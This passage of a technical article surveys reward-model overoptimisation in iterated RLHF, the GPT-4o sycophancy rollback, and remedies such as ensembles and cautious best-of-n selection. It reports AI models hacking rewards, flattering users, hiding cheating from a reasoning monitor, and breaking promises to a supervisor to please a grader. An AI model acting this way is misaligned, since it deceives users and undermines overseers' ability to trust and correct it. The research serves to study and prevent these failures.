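The derivation assumes that the reward model ranks all answers in one fixed order, that answers almost never repeat or tie, and that training reproduces the selected distribution exactly. The last assumption is the least realistic. Even after many rounds of SFT on winners, the policy of Dong and colleagues scored below a single best-of-32 selection from the starting model. *Faster WIND* (2024) describes BOND as an approximation to best-of-n, with a reference policy that can move during training. Real rounds of this kind compound more slowly than in the table.

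Ties slow the process further, because once most answers share the top score, later rounds have little left to select.

The chat teacher's rounds use GRPO, which can have the opposite effect because, unlike best-of-n, it does not limit how much likelier an answer can become. The pairwise GenRM may also not rank answers in a fixed order. The formula describes the mechanism in these rounds but cannot predict which round will have the highest gold reward.

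### Four rounds with a retrained reward model

The derivation also keeps the reward model frozen, whereas many developers retrain it. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested how much this helps. They used AlpacaFarm, a public set of 52,000 instructions, and a policy with 410 million parameters. Each of their four rounds had three steps:

1. The current policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model chose between them.
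2. The researchers trained a new Bradley–Terry reward model on these choices, always starting from the same base model. Most experiments used reward models with 70 million parameters, and some used 160 million.
3. PPO trained the policy against the reward model for 6,000 steps, with a very weak KL penalty.

The experiments used eight random seeds for nearly every configuration. In the first round, the gold reward collapsed once the policy had moved about 200 nats from the SFT model, and it ended below zero. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the SFT model and trained against newer reward models kept a positive gold reward even at such distances.

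The experiments varied what each round inherited from earlier ones. For the reward model's training data, they compared three options: the latest comparisons alone, a fixed-size sample from all rounds, and everything collected so far. Using everything worked best, most clearly between 50 and 200 nats. The fixed-size sample did only slightly better than the latest comparisons alone, so most of the benefit probably came from having more data. By the fourth round, the full collection held 4,000 comparisons, while the other two options held 1,000 each.

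Reward models from different rounds were also combined by averaging their scores, averaging their weights or taking the lowest score. With the small reward models, averaging did about as well as using the newest one alone. With the larger ones, by the fourth round, averaging the scores or taking the lowest came close to the result of pooling all the data.

The policy used to start each round also mattered. Restarting from the SFT model every time was the safest choice, although it discards what the policy has learned and so limits how far it can improve. When each round continued from the previous round's policy, the model overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to falling entropy, meaning that the policy's answers had become too alike for further training to change much. The stock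 phrase that appears in every answer is an extreme case of the same problem.

As a compromise, each round started from a blend of the previous policy's weights and that policy's own initial weights. Results improved steadily on average, but the seeds that had overoptimised badly did not recover.

For most methods, gains levelled off after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four. Average scores did not capture part of this overoptimisation. Even in later rounds, the full distributions of proxy and gold scores diverged again as the policy moved far from the SFT model.

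The first round may have made retraining look unusually effective, because it used only 1,000 comparisons and Gao and colleagues saw almost no benefit with fewer than 2,000. Diminishing returns from extra comparisons may also explain the levelling off. If the peak gold reward follows the $\sqrt{\log M}$ law, going from 1,000 to 2,000 comparisons raises it by about 5%, but going from 3,000 to 4,000 raises it by less than 2%.

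### What carries over to a generative judge

The policy in this simulation was more than 1,300 times smaller than Ultra, and the reward models were smaller still, whereas NVIDIA's judge is as large as its policy. The labels came from a model whose judgements were always consistent. The figures of three rounds and 200 nats are therefore weak evidence of when a chat teacher would overoptimise.

The reasons behind the results apply whether or not the judge is generative, since each round produces more answers unlike those the judge learned from. The fiction study by Raychev and colleagues showed that fixed GenRMs can be overoptimised too. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* reports that, even with reasoning judges, "substantial failure cases still remain".

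The warning about recovery should also apply here, because it concerns the policy more than the judge. If all 16 emails to the flatmate apologise three times, even a perfect judge cannot select one that apologises once. This evidence suggests that the starting point of each of the chat teacher's rounds matters a great deal, but NVIDIA has not disclosed it.

The findings about pooling data apply only to developers who retrain their reward model. Neither Wolf and colleagues nor Raychev and colleagues retrained a generative reward model between rounds, so it is unknown how much one would gain from fresh labels.

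### When retraining repeats the error

Retraining the reward model helps only if the new labels reveal its old errors, and comparisons between the current policy's answers may not. If every email the policy writes apologises three times, labellers comparing two of them cannot show that they would have preferred a single apology. This is a reason to keep comparisons collected before the habit spread.

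Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, identify a further problem. The policy's answers become the reward model's next training data, so each answer affects both the current score and future ones. They show that a policy optimised with this feedback in mind would maximise

$$\tilde{r}(x,y) = r(x,y) + \big\langle \bar{g},\, I(x,y) \big\rangle$$

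instead of the score $r(x,y)$ alone. Here $I(x,y)$ is the change in the retrained reward model's parameters if answer $y$ had slightly more weight in its training data. The vector $\bar{g}$ is the direction in which those parameters would have to move to raise the policy's average score. The product of the two measures how much the answer would raise or lower future scores.

An overrated answer typically earns a high score now, but accurate feedback on it would lower later scores, so the second term penalises it. Because standard RLHF omits this term, the policy moves towards overrated answers, and the reward model has to learn mostly from them. Gauthier and colleagues call the result alignment collapse, a loop in which retraining reinforces the errors that the policy exploits.

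In tests on small networks, collapse was especially likely when the reward model was too simple to represent what people wanted, a problem that more data cannot fix. Adding an approximation of the missing term improved the answers of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. However, the proofs assume that the reward model has a single best fit to any dataset, which is not true of large neural networks. The work shows that retraining can fail, but does not establish how often this happens with large reward models.

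### New principles for the same judge

NVIDIA's chat teacher falls between the frozen and retrained cases, because new principles can change how the GenRM ranks answers even though its weights stay the same.

Changing how the reward model ranks responses interrupts the compounding of a bad habit across rounds, such as excessive apologising. If developers add "apologise at most once" to the reward model's prompt after the first round, the policy still writes some plain emails for best-of-n to select. If they kept training the policy while waiting for new labels, the habit might spread until too few plain emails remained to select from.

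The best evidence for this approach comes from Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. They trained a 35-billion-parameter policy on two tasks, replying to counselling patients and writing short stories. A fixed Bradley–Terry model supplied the main reward. Every five steps, another language model checked 32 of the policy's recent answers for bad habits that the reward model seemed to encourage, and could add one written penalty to a list. A judge then checked every new answer against the list, and each penalty that applied reduced the reward by half a point.

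The table gives scores on separate benchmarks for each task, at the best point in training and after 200 steps.

| Task | Reward model only, best | Reward model only, final | With penalties, best | With penalties, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling | 3.69 | 3.37 | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Short stories | 58.9 | 54.8 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

Without penalties, the reward model's scores ended higher, but the benchmark scores fell well below their peak. The share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost zero to about 60%, and almost every story eventually contained the word "galactic". With penalties, quality peaked higher and declined less.

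As an alternative, Baldo and colleagues retrained the reward model on the habits that their method had found. The policy still hacked the retrained model, and penalties still improved the results. Retraining is therefore not a dependable fix, even when developers know what is wrong.

The experiment differs from NVIDIA's practice in ways that favour the penalties. They could be revised 40 times in 200 steps, whereas NVIDIA describes changes between rounds. Each penalty subtracted a fixed amount, but a GenRM weighs a principle against everything else in its reasoning, so other qualities may outweigh it. The benchmarks also did not measure human approval directly.

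The main argument against relying on new principles is that they correct only faults that someone has noticed. In the counselling task, replies beginning with "Okay" spread at the same rate with and without the method until a penalty was added for that opening. A frozen GenRM keeps all its unnoticed errors, which continue to compound in every round. New human comparisons can reveal a fault that nobody thought to look for, because annotators can reject an answer without being able to say why.

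The policy can also satisfy the wording of a principle but miss its purpose. A judge told to reward no more than one apology might accept an email that says sorry once and then "I feel terrible about this" twice. The survey of reward hacking by Wang and colleagues describes a more serious case from coding. When researchers included a monitor of the model's written reasoning in its reward, the model learned to cheat without revealing its intention in that reasoning.

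A principle may also have side effects. "Apologise at most once" suits an email about overdue rent but not an email to a flatmate whose bicycle the user has wrecked. Unless developers collect human comparisons for such cases, they have none to check how the judge applies the new rule there.

On balance, new principles are a good way to stop a known fault quickly, but they do not replace fresh labels for finding unknown faults. NVIDIA retrained the judge for Nemotron 3.5 Super, but did so between models rather than between the rounds of one chat teacher. A direct test would run the same rounds twice, once with new principles and once with new labels, and have people compare the resulting policies.

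### A judge and a policy from the same model

Ultra's GenRM and policy share an origin, which is not unusual. According to *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), developers typically build Bradley–Terry reward models from the SFT model.

A judge as capable as its policy is harder to fool, but if both come from the same SFT model, they may share its mistakes. Suppose that model learned the wrong notice period for ending a tenancy. The policy may include the error in an email to a flatmate, and the judge will not penalise it. The judge may even prefer that email to one that advises checking the lease, because a definite date seems more helpful. Repeated rounds would then make the policy more likely to repeat the error.

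Fine-tuning on human preferences should remove some shared errors, mainly those that affect many of the comparisons. It is less likely to correct an error about an obscure fact that none of the comparisons mention, and repeated judgements would not catch that error either.

As part of a hypothesis about reward hacking, Wang and colleagues propose that policies and evaluators tend to adapt to each other and settle on shared blind spots. The evidence for this in chat is indirect. To measure the effect, researchers would need to compare two judges of equal size and accuracy, one built from the policy's own SFT model and one from another model family. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* reports no such comparison.

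### Benchmarks as a second proxy

Developers choose data to raise scores on NVIDIA's internal chat benchmarks, so these scores influence training from round to round even though they are not part of the reward. Over several rounds, the policy can overfit to the benchmarks as well as to the GenRM.

Some of the apparent gain from picking the best-scoring version is luck. Suppose developers try eight equally good versions of a round, and the random error in each benchmark score has a standard deviation of about one point. The top-scoring version will look about 1.4 points better than average, although nothing has improved. Testing it on new prompts would expose this error, but not a consistent bias, such as a benchmark judge's preference for confident prose, because the bias would favour the same version again.

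If the GenRM rewards a fault that the benchmarks don't measure, that fault can grow in every round while the GenRM and benchmark scores both improve.

### The GPT-4o rollback

This kind of failure reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing it on Friday 25 April, changed the system prompt on Sunday night to soften the behaviour, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

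OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how an April update made the model more sycophantic. OpenAI had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since May 2024, each combining many separately tested changes. The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

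OpenAI's tests did not stop it from releasing a sycophantic model. Offline evaluations, which OpenAI calls a "proxy" for usefulness, generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. None of the release evaluations measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results and released it, a decision it later called wrong.

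The users' approval was genuine, but it was a proxy. A person who asks whether to send an angry email to a flatmate may give a thumbs-up to "you have every right to be furious" and regret the email the next day. OpenAI said in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Most preference datasets have the same limitation because they record people's comparisons of single answers.

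The OpenAI case resembles a chat teacher's rounds because developers changed what the reward favoured, checked the result against familiar measures and missed a quality that those measures did not cover. Adding a principle such as "be supportive" could upset the balance in a similar way if it led the judge to give less weight to honesty. However, OpenAI does not say that a GenRM was involved, and it blames a new reward signal and other changes made together, not many rounds against an unchanged judge. The rollback shows that several proxies can agree and still be wrong, but not that repetition was the cause.

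### Policies that follow the grader

A policy can overoptimise without representing the judge. For example, extra apologies can spread simply because they score well. Training might also produce a model that works out what the judge rewards and acts on that, which *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls reward-seeking.

Such a model is hard to recognise because it behaves like a well-intentioned one whenever the grader rewards what developers want. Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI therefore created a conflict between the two preferences by fine-tuning two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other's, the preferences are reversed. Any difference in the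 copies' behaviour then shows whose preference the model follows.

They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one reinforcement learning run. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, although it needed the tool to finish a coding task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
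|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed a similar pattern. The researchers also tested harmless matters of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, leadership and EU law, though the trend was strong in some tests and weak or uncertain in others. There was little change in conflicts that did not involve the grader.

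This training run differed from a chat teacher's RLHF. It aimed to improve o3's capabilities and included no safety training, and the tests concerned coding and agentic tasks. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the situations they tested. They suggest, but did not test, that a model trained by RLHF might be most aware of what is rewarded in conversation.

If a chat policy did develop the tendency, changing the principles between rounds would be less effective than it appeared. Training with "apologise at most once" might teach the policy only that this judge currently rewards fewer apologies, without teaching it that people find repeated apologies tiresome. The policy would then score well on any benchmark it recognised as a test, but could behave differently elsewhere. Researchers could check for this by giving copies of the same policy documents that make opposite claims about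 what the judge rewards, and measuring whether the copies' answers differ more for a policy from a late round than for one from an early round.

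## Ways to limit overoptimisation

Developers can optimise the reward less, choose among answers more cautiously, improve the reward model, or update it as the policy changes. Most experiments on these remedies used small reward models that give one number per answer, unlike the chat teacher's GenRM.

### Applying less pressure

The remedy that takes the least compute is to reduce n. Best-of-n can make an answer at most n times as likely, which also limits how much it can magnify the judge's mistakes. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* derives a bound from this. If a judge puts 1% of pairs of ordinary answers in the wrong order, the true win rate of best-of-16 over ordinary answers can be at most 16 points below the win rate measured by the judge. For best-of-64, the limit is 64 points. Judges of chat get far more than 1% of pairs wrong, so the bound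 is too loose for choosing n in practice.

*Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites a finding by Dubois and colleagues (2023) that best-of-n got worse once n exceeded 16 when 25% of the preference labels were noisy. Real annotators disagree at about that rate.

GRPO has no such built-in limit, so developers add a KL penalty, which may have to be strong. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used PPO to train a 1.4-billion-parameter policy against 44-million-parameter reward models, with a quarter of the preference labels flipped. With a single reward model, overoptimisation disappeared only at a penalty of 0.2, which also significantly reduced the gold reward.

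A KL penalty cannot repair a wrong ranking. For two answers A and B to the same prompt, the policy that maximises reward minus the penalty satisfies

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\; e^{(r(A)-r(B))/\beta}.$$

Suppose the starting policy can write only two emails and is equally likely to write either. Email A apologises five times and email B once. People prefer B, but the reward model scores A 5 and B 4. The ideal policy then writes A 88% of the time with $\beta = 0.5$, 73% with $\beta = 1$ and 56% with $\beta = 4$. No value of $\beta$ brings the share below the original 50%. A stronger penalty reduces the damage, but it reduces the benefit from correctly ranked pairs in the same way.

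The policy can exploit extreme errors in the reward model while incurring almost no KL penalty. Suppose the reward model scores one garbled answer 1,000 points too high, and the policy writes it once in a million attempts. Raising its probability to 1% adds about 10 points to the average score but only 0.08 nats to the KL divergence. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyses this weakness. NVIDIA's judge avoids the most extreme version because its helpfulness scores stop at 5.

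Stopping training early gives up some proxy reward to limit overoptimisation. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty affected the gold reward in much the same way. To choose a stopping point, developers can save the policy at intervals and ask people to compare each saved version's answers with the starting policy's on prompts kept out of training. They then keep the version people like best, even if a later one has a higher proxy reward.

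With 400 comparisons per version, the win rate has a standard error of about 2.5 points, which is small enough to tell a 55% win rate from 50%, but not from 53%. People who see one pair at a time may also miss a pattern that recurs across prompts, such as the shared opening line in the fiction study. Showing them a page of answers to different prompts would make such patterns easier to spot.

Stopping early does not correct the reward model's errors. If the next round continues from the saved policy with the same reward model, it resumes the same optimisation.

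### Selecting more cautiously

The highest of many scores is likely to be an overestimate. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse at auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated the item's value. To correct for this, they hedge by making the choice depend less on the top score.

One way to hedge is soft best-of-n, introduced in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025). It picks answer $i$ at random with probability

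$$P(i) = \frac{e^{\lambda r_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{\lambda r_j}}.$$

With $\lambda = 0$, every answer is equally likely to be chosen. As $\lambda$ grows, the rule approaches ordinary best-of-n.

To choose $\lambda$, Khalaf and colleagues need true reward scores from people or a stronger judge for a sample of answers. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, searches for the point where a higher proxy score no longer goes with a higher true reward among the answers being selected. Favouring high scores more strongly beyond that point lowers the true reward. HedgeTune can also choose n for ordinary best-of-n, where the search is simple because, under their assumptions, the true reward has at most one turning point as n grows.

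In an artificial test, the researchers made the proxy misleading only for the 5% of answers it scored highest. From about n = 50, soft best-of-n with the best $\lambda$ achieved roughly 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n. They also trained 44-million-parameter proxies on labels from a larger gold model. When these proxies led to overoptimisation, a well-chosen $\lambda$ kept the gold reward at its peak. When a proxy's scores conflicted with the gold model's throughout, the best setting was $\lambda = 0$, which ignores the proxy.

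The best strength for soft selection may depend on the goal. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested soft selection among 75 candidates in models that control robots. No single strength was best for both completing tasks and avoiding safety violations under every type of error, and the paper describes the benefit of soft selection as modest.

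Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, propose a pessimistic rule. It aims to sample from

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\max\!\left(0,\; \frac{r(x,y)-\tau(x)}{\beta}\right),$$

where the threshold $\tau(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Answers below the threshold are never chosen. Above it, the multiplier grows in proportion to the score, whereas under a KL penalty it grows exponentially, so a rare answer with an inflated score gains much less. The formula is the exact solution of the usual objective with a different penalty, the chi-squared divergence, in place of KL. In practice, the method estimates the threshold from a batch of samples and then accepts or rejects answers at random in line with the formula.

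Huang, Block and colleagues prove that, for a fixed $\beta$, the pessimistic rule's expected quality stays above a guaranteed level however many answers it samples, whereas best-of-n has no such guarantee. They tested both on questions with checkable answers, sampling up to 8,192 answers from the small model Phi-3-Mini. On school mathematics with the weakest reward model, best-of-n lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to a single answer, while the pessimistic rule raised it by 0.9%. With the strongest reward model, best-of-n gained slightly more, 13.1% against 12.4%. Many of the differences were within the margin of error. The comparison also favoured the pessimistic rule, because the researchers tuned its $\beta$ but kept n very large for best-of-n.

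*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* disputes the need for such an elaborate method. It proves that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is already close to the best possible when the goal is a high win rate. For developers who want extra samples to be harmless, it offers a simpler rule: sample n answers and pick one at random from the top n/M. With M = 16, developers would pick from the top 4 of 64 answers or the top 16 of 256. More samples then identify the top sixteenth more precisely without adding optimisation pressure. Developers still have to choose M, and the evidence for the rule is mathematical.

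Other rules favour answers that both score highly and are typical of the policy. *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* (2024) found that adding a KL term to best-of-n selection did not help in most cases. Its method instead raises the score of answers that resemble the other samples. This requires comparing every pair of answers, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of n.

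*From Curiosity to Caution*, by Yu and colleagues, estimates how unfamiliar each answer is. A small network learns to predict the reward model's internal activations on the policy's ordinary answers. Its predictions are worse for unfamiliar text, so the size of its error, $a(x,y)$, serves as a measure of novelty. Selection then uses

$$r_{\text{cautious}}(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\, a(x,y).$$

The next table applies three of these rules to a policy that can write only three emails, all equally likely. The scores and novelty values are invented.

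| Email | Score | Soft best-of-n, λ = 1 | Pessimistic rule, β = 0.6 | Novelty | Cautious score, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five apologies | 1.8 | 54% | 67% | 2.0 | 0.80 |
| Clear, one apology | 1.2 | 30% | 33% | 0.2 | 1.10 |
| Vague about the amount | 0.6 | 16% | 0% | 0.1 | 0.55 |

Ordinary best-of-n picks the email with five apologies whenever it is among the samples. Soft best-of-n (applied here to one copy of each email) and the pessimistic rule pick it less often, but still more often than any other email, because both depend only on the score. With the novelty penalty, the clear email wins instead.

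Yu and colleagues saw changes like this in practice. For one mathematics problem, the reward model ranked a long but wrong solution first out of 1,000, and the novelty penalty moved it to 996th. The next table shows the percentage of the time that the answer chosen from 512 was correct, using answers from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model.

| Test | Reward model only | Reward model with novelty penalty | Novelty penalty only |
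|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| Harder mathematics (MATH-500) | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| Mixed reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

On the two harder tests, the reward model was so unreliable that ignoring it worked best. Some of the gain may come from formatting, because the novelty penalty favoured solutions in the required format.

In chat, an unfamiliar answer may be unusually good, so the penalty could reject an original and tactful email along with a grovelling one. Over repeated rounds, if developers retrain the small network on each new policy's answers, an email with five apologies will stop looking unusual once over-apologising has spread. Keeping a version trained on the first policy's answers would avoid this, but it would also penalise real improvements that the first policy rarely produced.

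### Making the reward harder to exploit

An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models. Coste and colleagues trained five on the same data, changing only the random starting weights of the scoring layer and the order of the examples. They combined the scores by taking the average, taking the lowest, or subtracting a penalty for disagreement from the average:

$$r_{\text{ens}} = \bar r - \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} (r_i - \bar r)^2$$

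Suppose five models score the grovelling email 5, 5, 5, 5 and 1, and all score the clear one 4. The grovelling email has the higher average, 4.2 to 4. Subtracting the variance times $\lambda = 0.5$ lowers its score to 2.92 and leaves the clear email's at 4, so the clear email wins. It also wins if we use each email's lowest score, by 4 to 1.

The experiments used a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. In best-of-n selection with up to 12,500 answers, both cautious ways of combining reward models prevented overoptimisation, even with noisy labels. Plain averaging failed to prevent it when labels were noisy. With PPO, the cautious combinations reduced overoptimisation but needed a KL penalty of 0.01 to stop it, a twentieth of what a single reward model needed. They still helped when the reward models were about as large as the policy.

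An ensemble of reward models helps only where its members disagree. If they have all learned to reward apologies, comparing their scores won't reveal the error. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal et al., 2023) found that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it. Asking one GenRM for several judgements is a weaker safeguard, because they all come from the same weights. Judges built from different base models and trained on different comparisons should share fewer errors.

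NVIDIA chose a larger judge for Ultra to limit overoptimisation. In the fiction study, larger answer-only judges led to better policies, but the gain was less consistent with judges that reasoned first. A larger judge does not correct errors in the human labels, such as a habit of choosing the longer answer.

Rubrics can direct the judge's attention to the answers that matter most, which are the ones it ranks near the top. Only one best-of-16 winner in 65,536 comes from the bottom half of the policy's answers under the judge's ranking, and almost half of best-of-64 winners come from the top 1%. A judge that is good at telling bad answers from good ones can therefore still give poor guidance if it cannot tell good answers from excellent ones.

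Suppose the prompt asks for an email to a flatmate who has lost their job and owes rent. A criterion that almost every draft meets, such as "mentions the rent", doesn't help the reward model choose between the best drafts. To find better criteria, developers can show people two highly scored emails and ask which is better and why. Someone might answer that the better email suggests a payment date the flatmate could realistically meet. Criteria should also specify how much of a good quality is too much. For example, "acknowledges the lost job briefly, then states the amount" is better than "shows sympathy", which encourages the chat model to write a whole paragraph of sympathy.

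The written penalties of Baldo and colleagues support the general idea, since they raised peak quality and slowed the later decline. But those penalties targeted bad habits, which are easier to describe than excellence. Training also optimises for any new criteria, so developers need to check the highest-scoring answers again afterwards.

### Letting the reward model follow the policy

Fresh human labels keep the reward model up to date with the policy but are slow to collect. Two recent methods update the reward model without them.

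Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 policy and a Bradley–Terry reward model of the same size. Their method alternates between the two:

1. The policy writes five answers to each prompt. The reward model scores them, and DPO trains the policy on the resulting pairs.
2. The old and new policies answer another set of prompts. The method labels the new policy's answer as the better one and retrains the reward model on these pairs, mixed with pairs from step 1.
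3. The updated reward model scores answers for the next round of policy training.

A filter removes pairs from step 2 if the existing reward model strongly prefers the old policy's answer.

On AlpacaEval 2, the policy's length-corrected win rate rose from 23.1% to 38.4% after one policy update and 54.1% after two. Iterative DPO with a frozen reward model reached 47.2% after three. The reward model also improved, from 84.7% to 87.0% on a standard benchmark. A different policy, a Mistral model, scored 46.8% when trained against the updated reward model and 42.0% when trained against the original.

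The label in step 2 is reliable only if training has improved the answers. If the policy has just learned to apologise more, the reward model learns that apologetic answers are better. The filter cannot catch this error, because the existing reward model already favours apologies. Shi and colleagues also used the reward model to choose which saved version of the policy to keep, so that check would miss the same error. They restarted training from the original models for a second cycle, and both models improved again. They warn that overoptimisation may occur if the cycles continue without limit.

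*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues) introduces R2M, a method that updates the reward model at every training step. The reward model receives the policy's internal activations along with the text of each answer. The updates change only the scoring layer and a small module that reads the activations. For each prompt, the training pair consists of the answers that the reward model itself scored highest and lowest. An extra term in the loss pushes the scores of answers to the same prompt further apart.

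R2M raised the length-corrected win rate from 29.5% to 35.6% with GRPO and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 policy. Updating the scoring layer without the policy's activations gave 32.0%. In a run with RLOO, a method similar to GRPO, the reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons rose from 72.3% to 78.6%. The accuracy gain is the more reassuring result because the labels for those comparisons did not come from the reward model's own scores.

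R2M nevertheless has much the same weakness as Mutual-Taught. If the reward model scores the most apologetic email highest, the next update treats that email as the correct choice and widens the gap between its score and the others. The policy and reward model can then drift together, consistent with Wang and colleagues' hypothesis that the two settle on shared blind spots. Their agreement would look like progress, but a few hundred new human comparisons of the latest answers in each round would help reveal the drift, even if developers used them only for testing.

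### Comparing the remedies

The last two columns show whether the experiments discussed so far tested each remedy with a GenRM and over several rounds.

| Remedy | Main cost | New human labels | Tested with a GenRM | Tested over several rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller n or stronger KL penalty | Smaller gains from correct scores | Useful for choosing the setting | No | No |
| Early stopping on human judgements | People compare each saved version | Yes | No; the fiction study tracked a gold model instead | No |
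| Soft best-of-n and the pessimistic rule | Many samples per prompt, plus tuning | For tuning, unless a stronger judge supplies the scores | No | No |
| Novelty penalty | One small extra network | No | No | No |
| Ensemble | Several reward models to train and run | No | No | Yes, by Wolf and colleagues, combining reward models from different rounds |
| Larger judge | More computation per judgement | No | Yes, with mixed results | No |
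| Rubrics and written penalties | Writing and checking criteria | A few, to find and check criteria | Partly; a judge applied penalties to a Bradley–Terry score | No, but the penalties changed during one run |
| Mutual-Taught | Repeated retraining of the reward model | No | No | Yes, two cycles |
| R2M | Small update at every step | No | No | No, one continuous run |

In experiments by Wolf and colleagues, accumulating human comparisons and restarting from the SFT model also helped over four rounds. Length control addresses only one of the features a policy can exploit.

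An ensemble takes much more compute when each judge is as large as Ultra's. With 2,048 comparisons per step, five judges would need to make 10,240, each with its own written reasoning. A team could save much of that compute by using one judge for training and the other four only to check saved versions of the policy. It could then send people the answers the judges disagree on most first.
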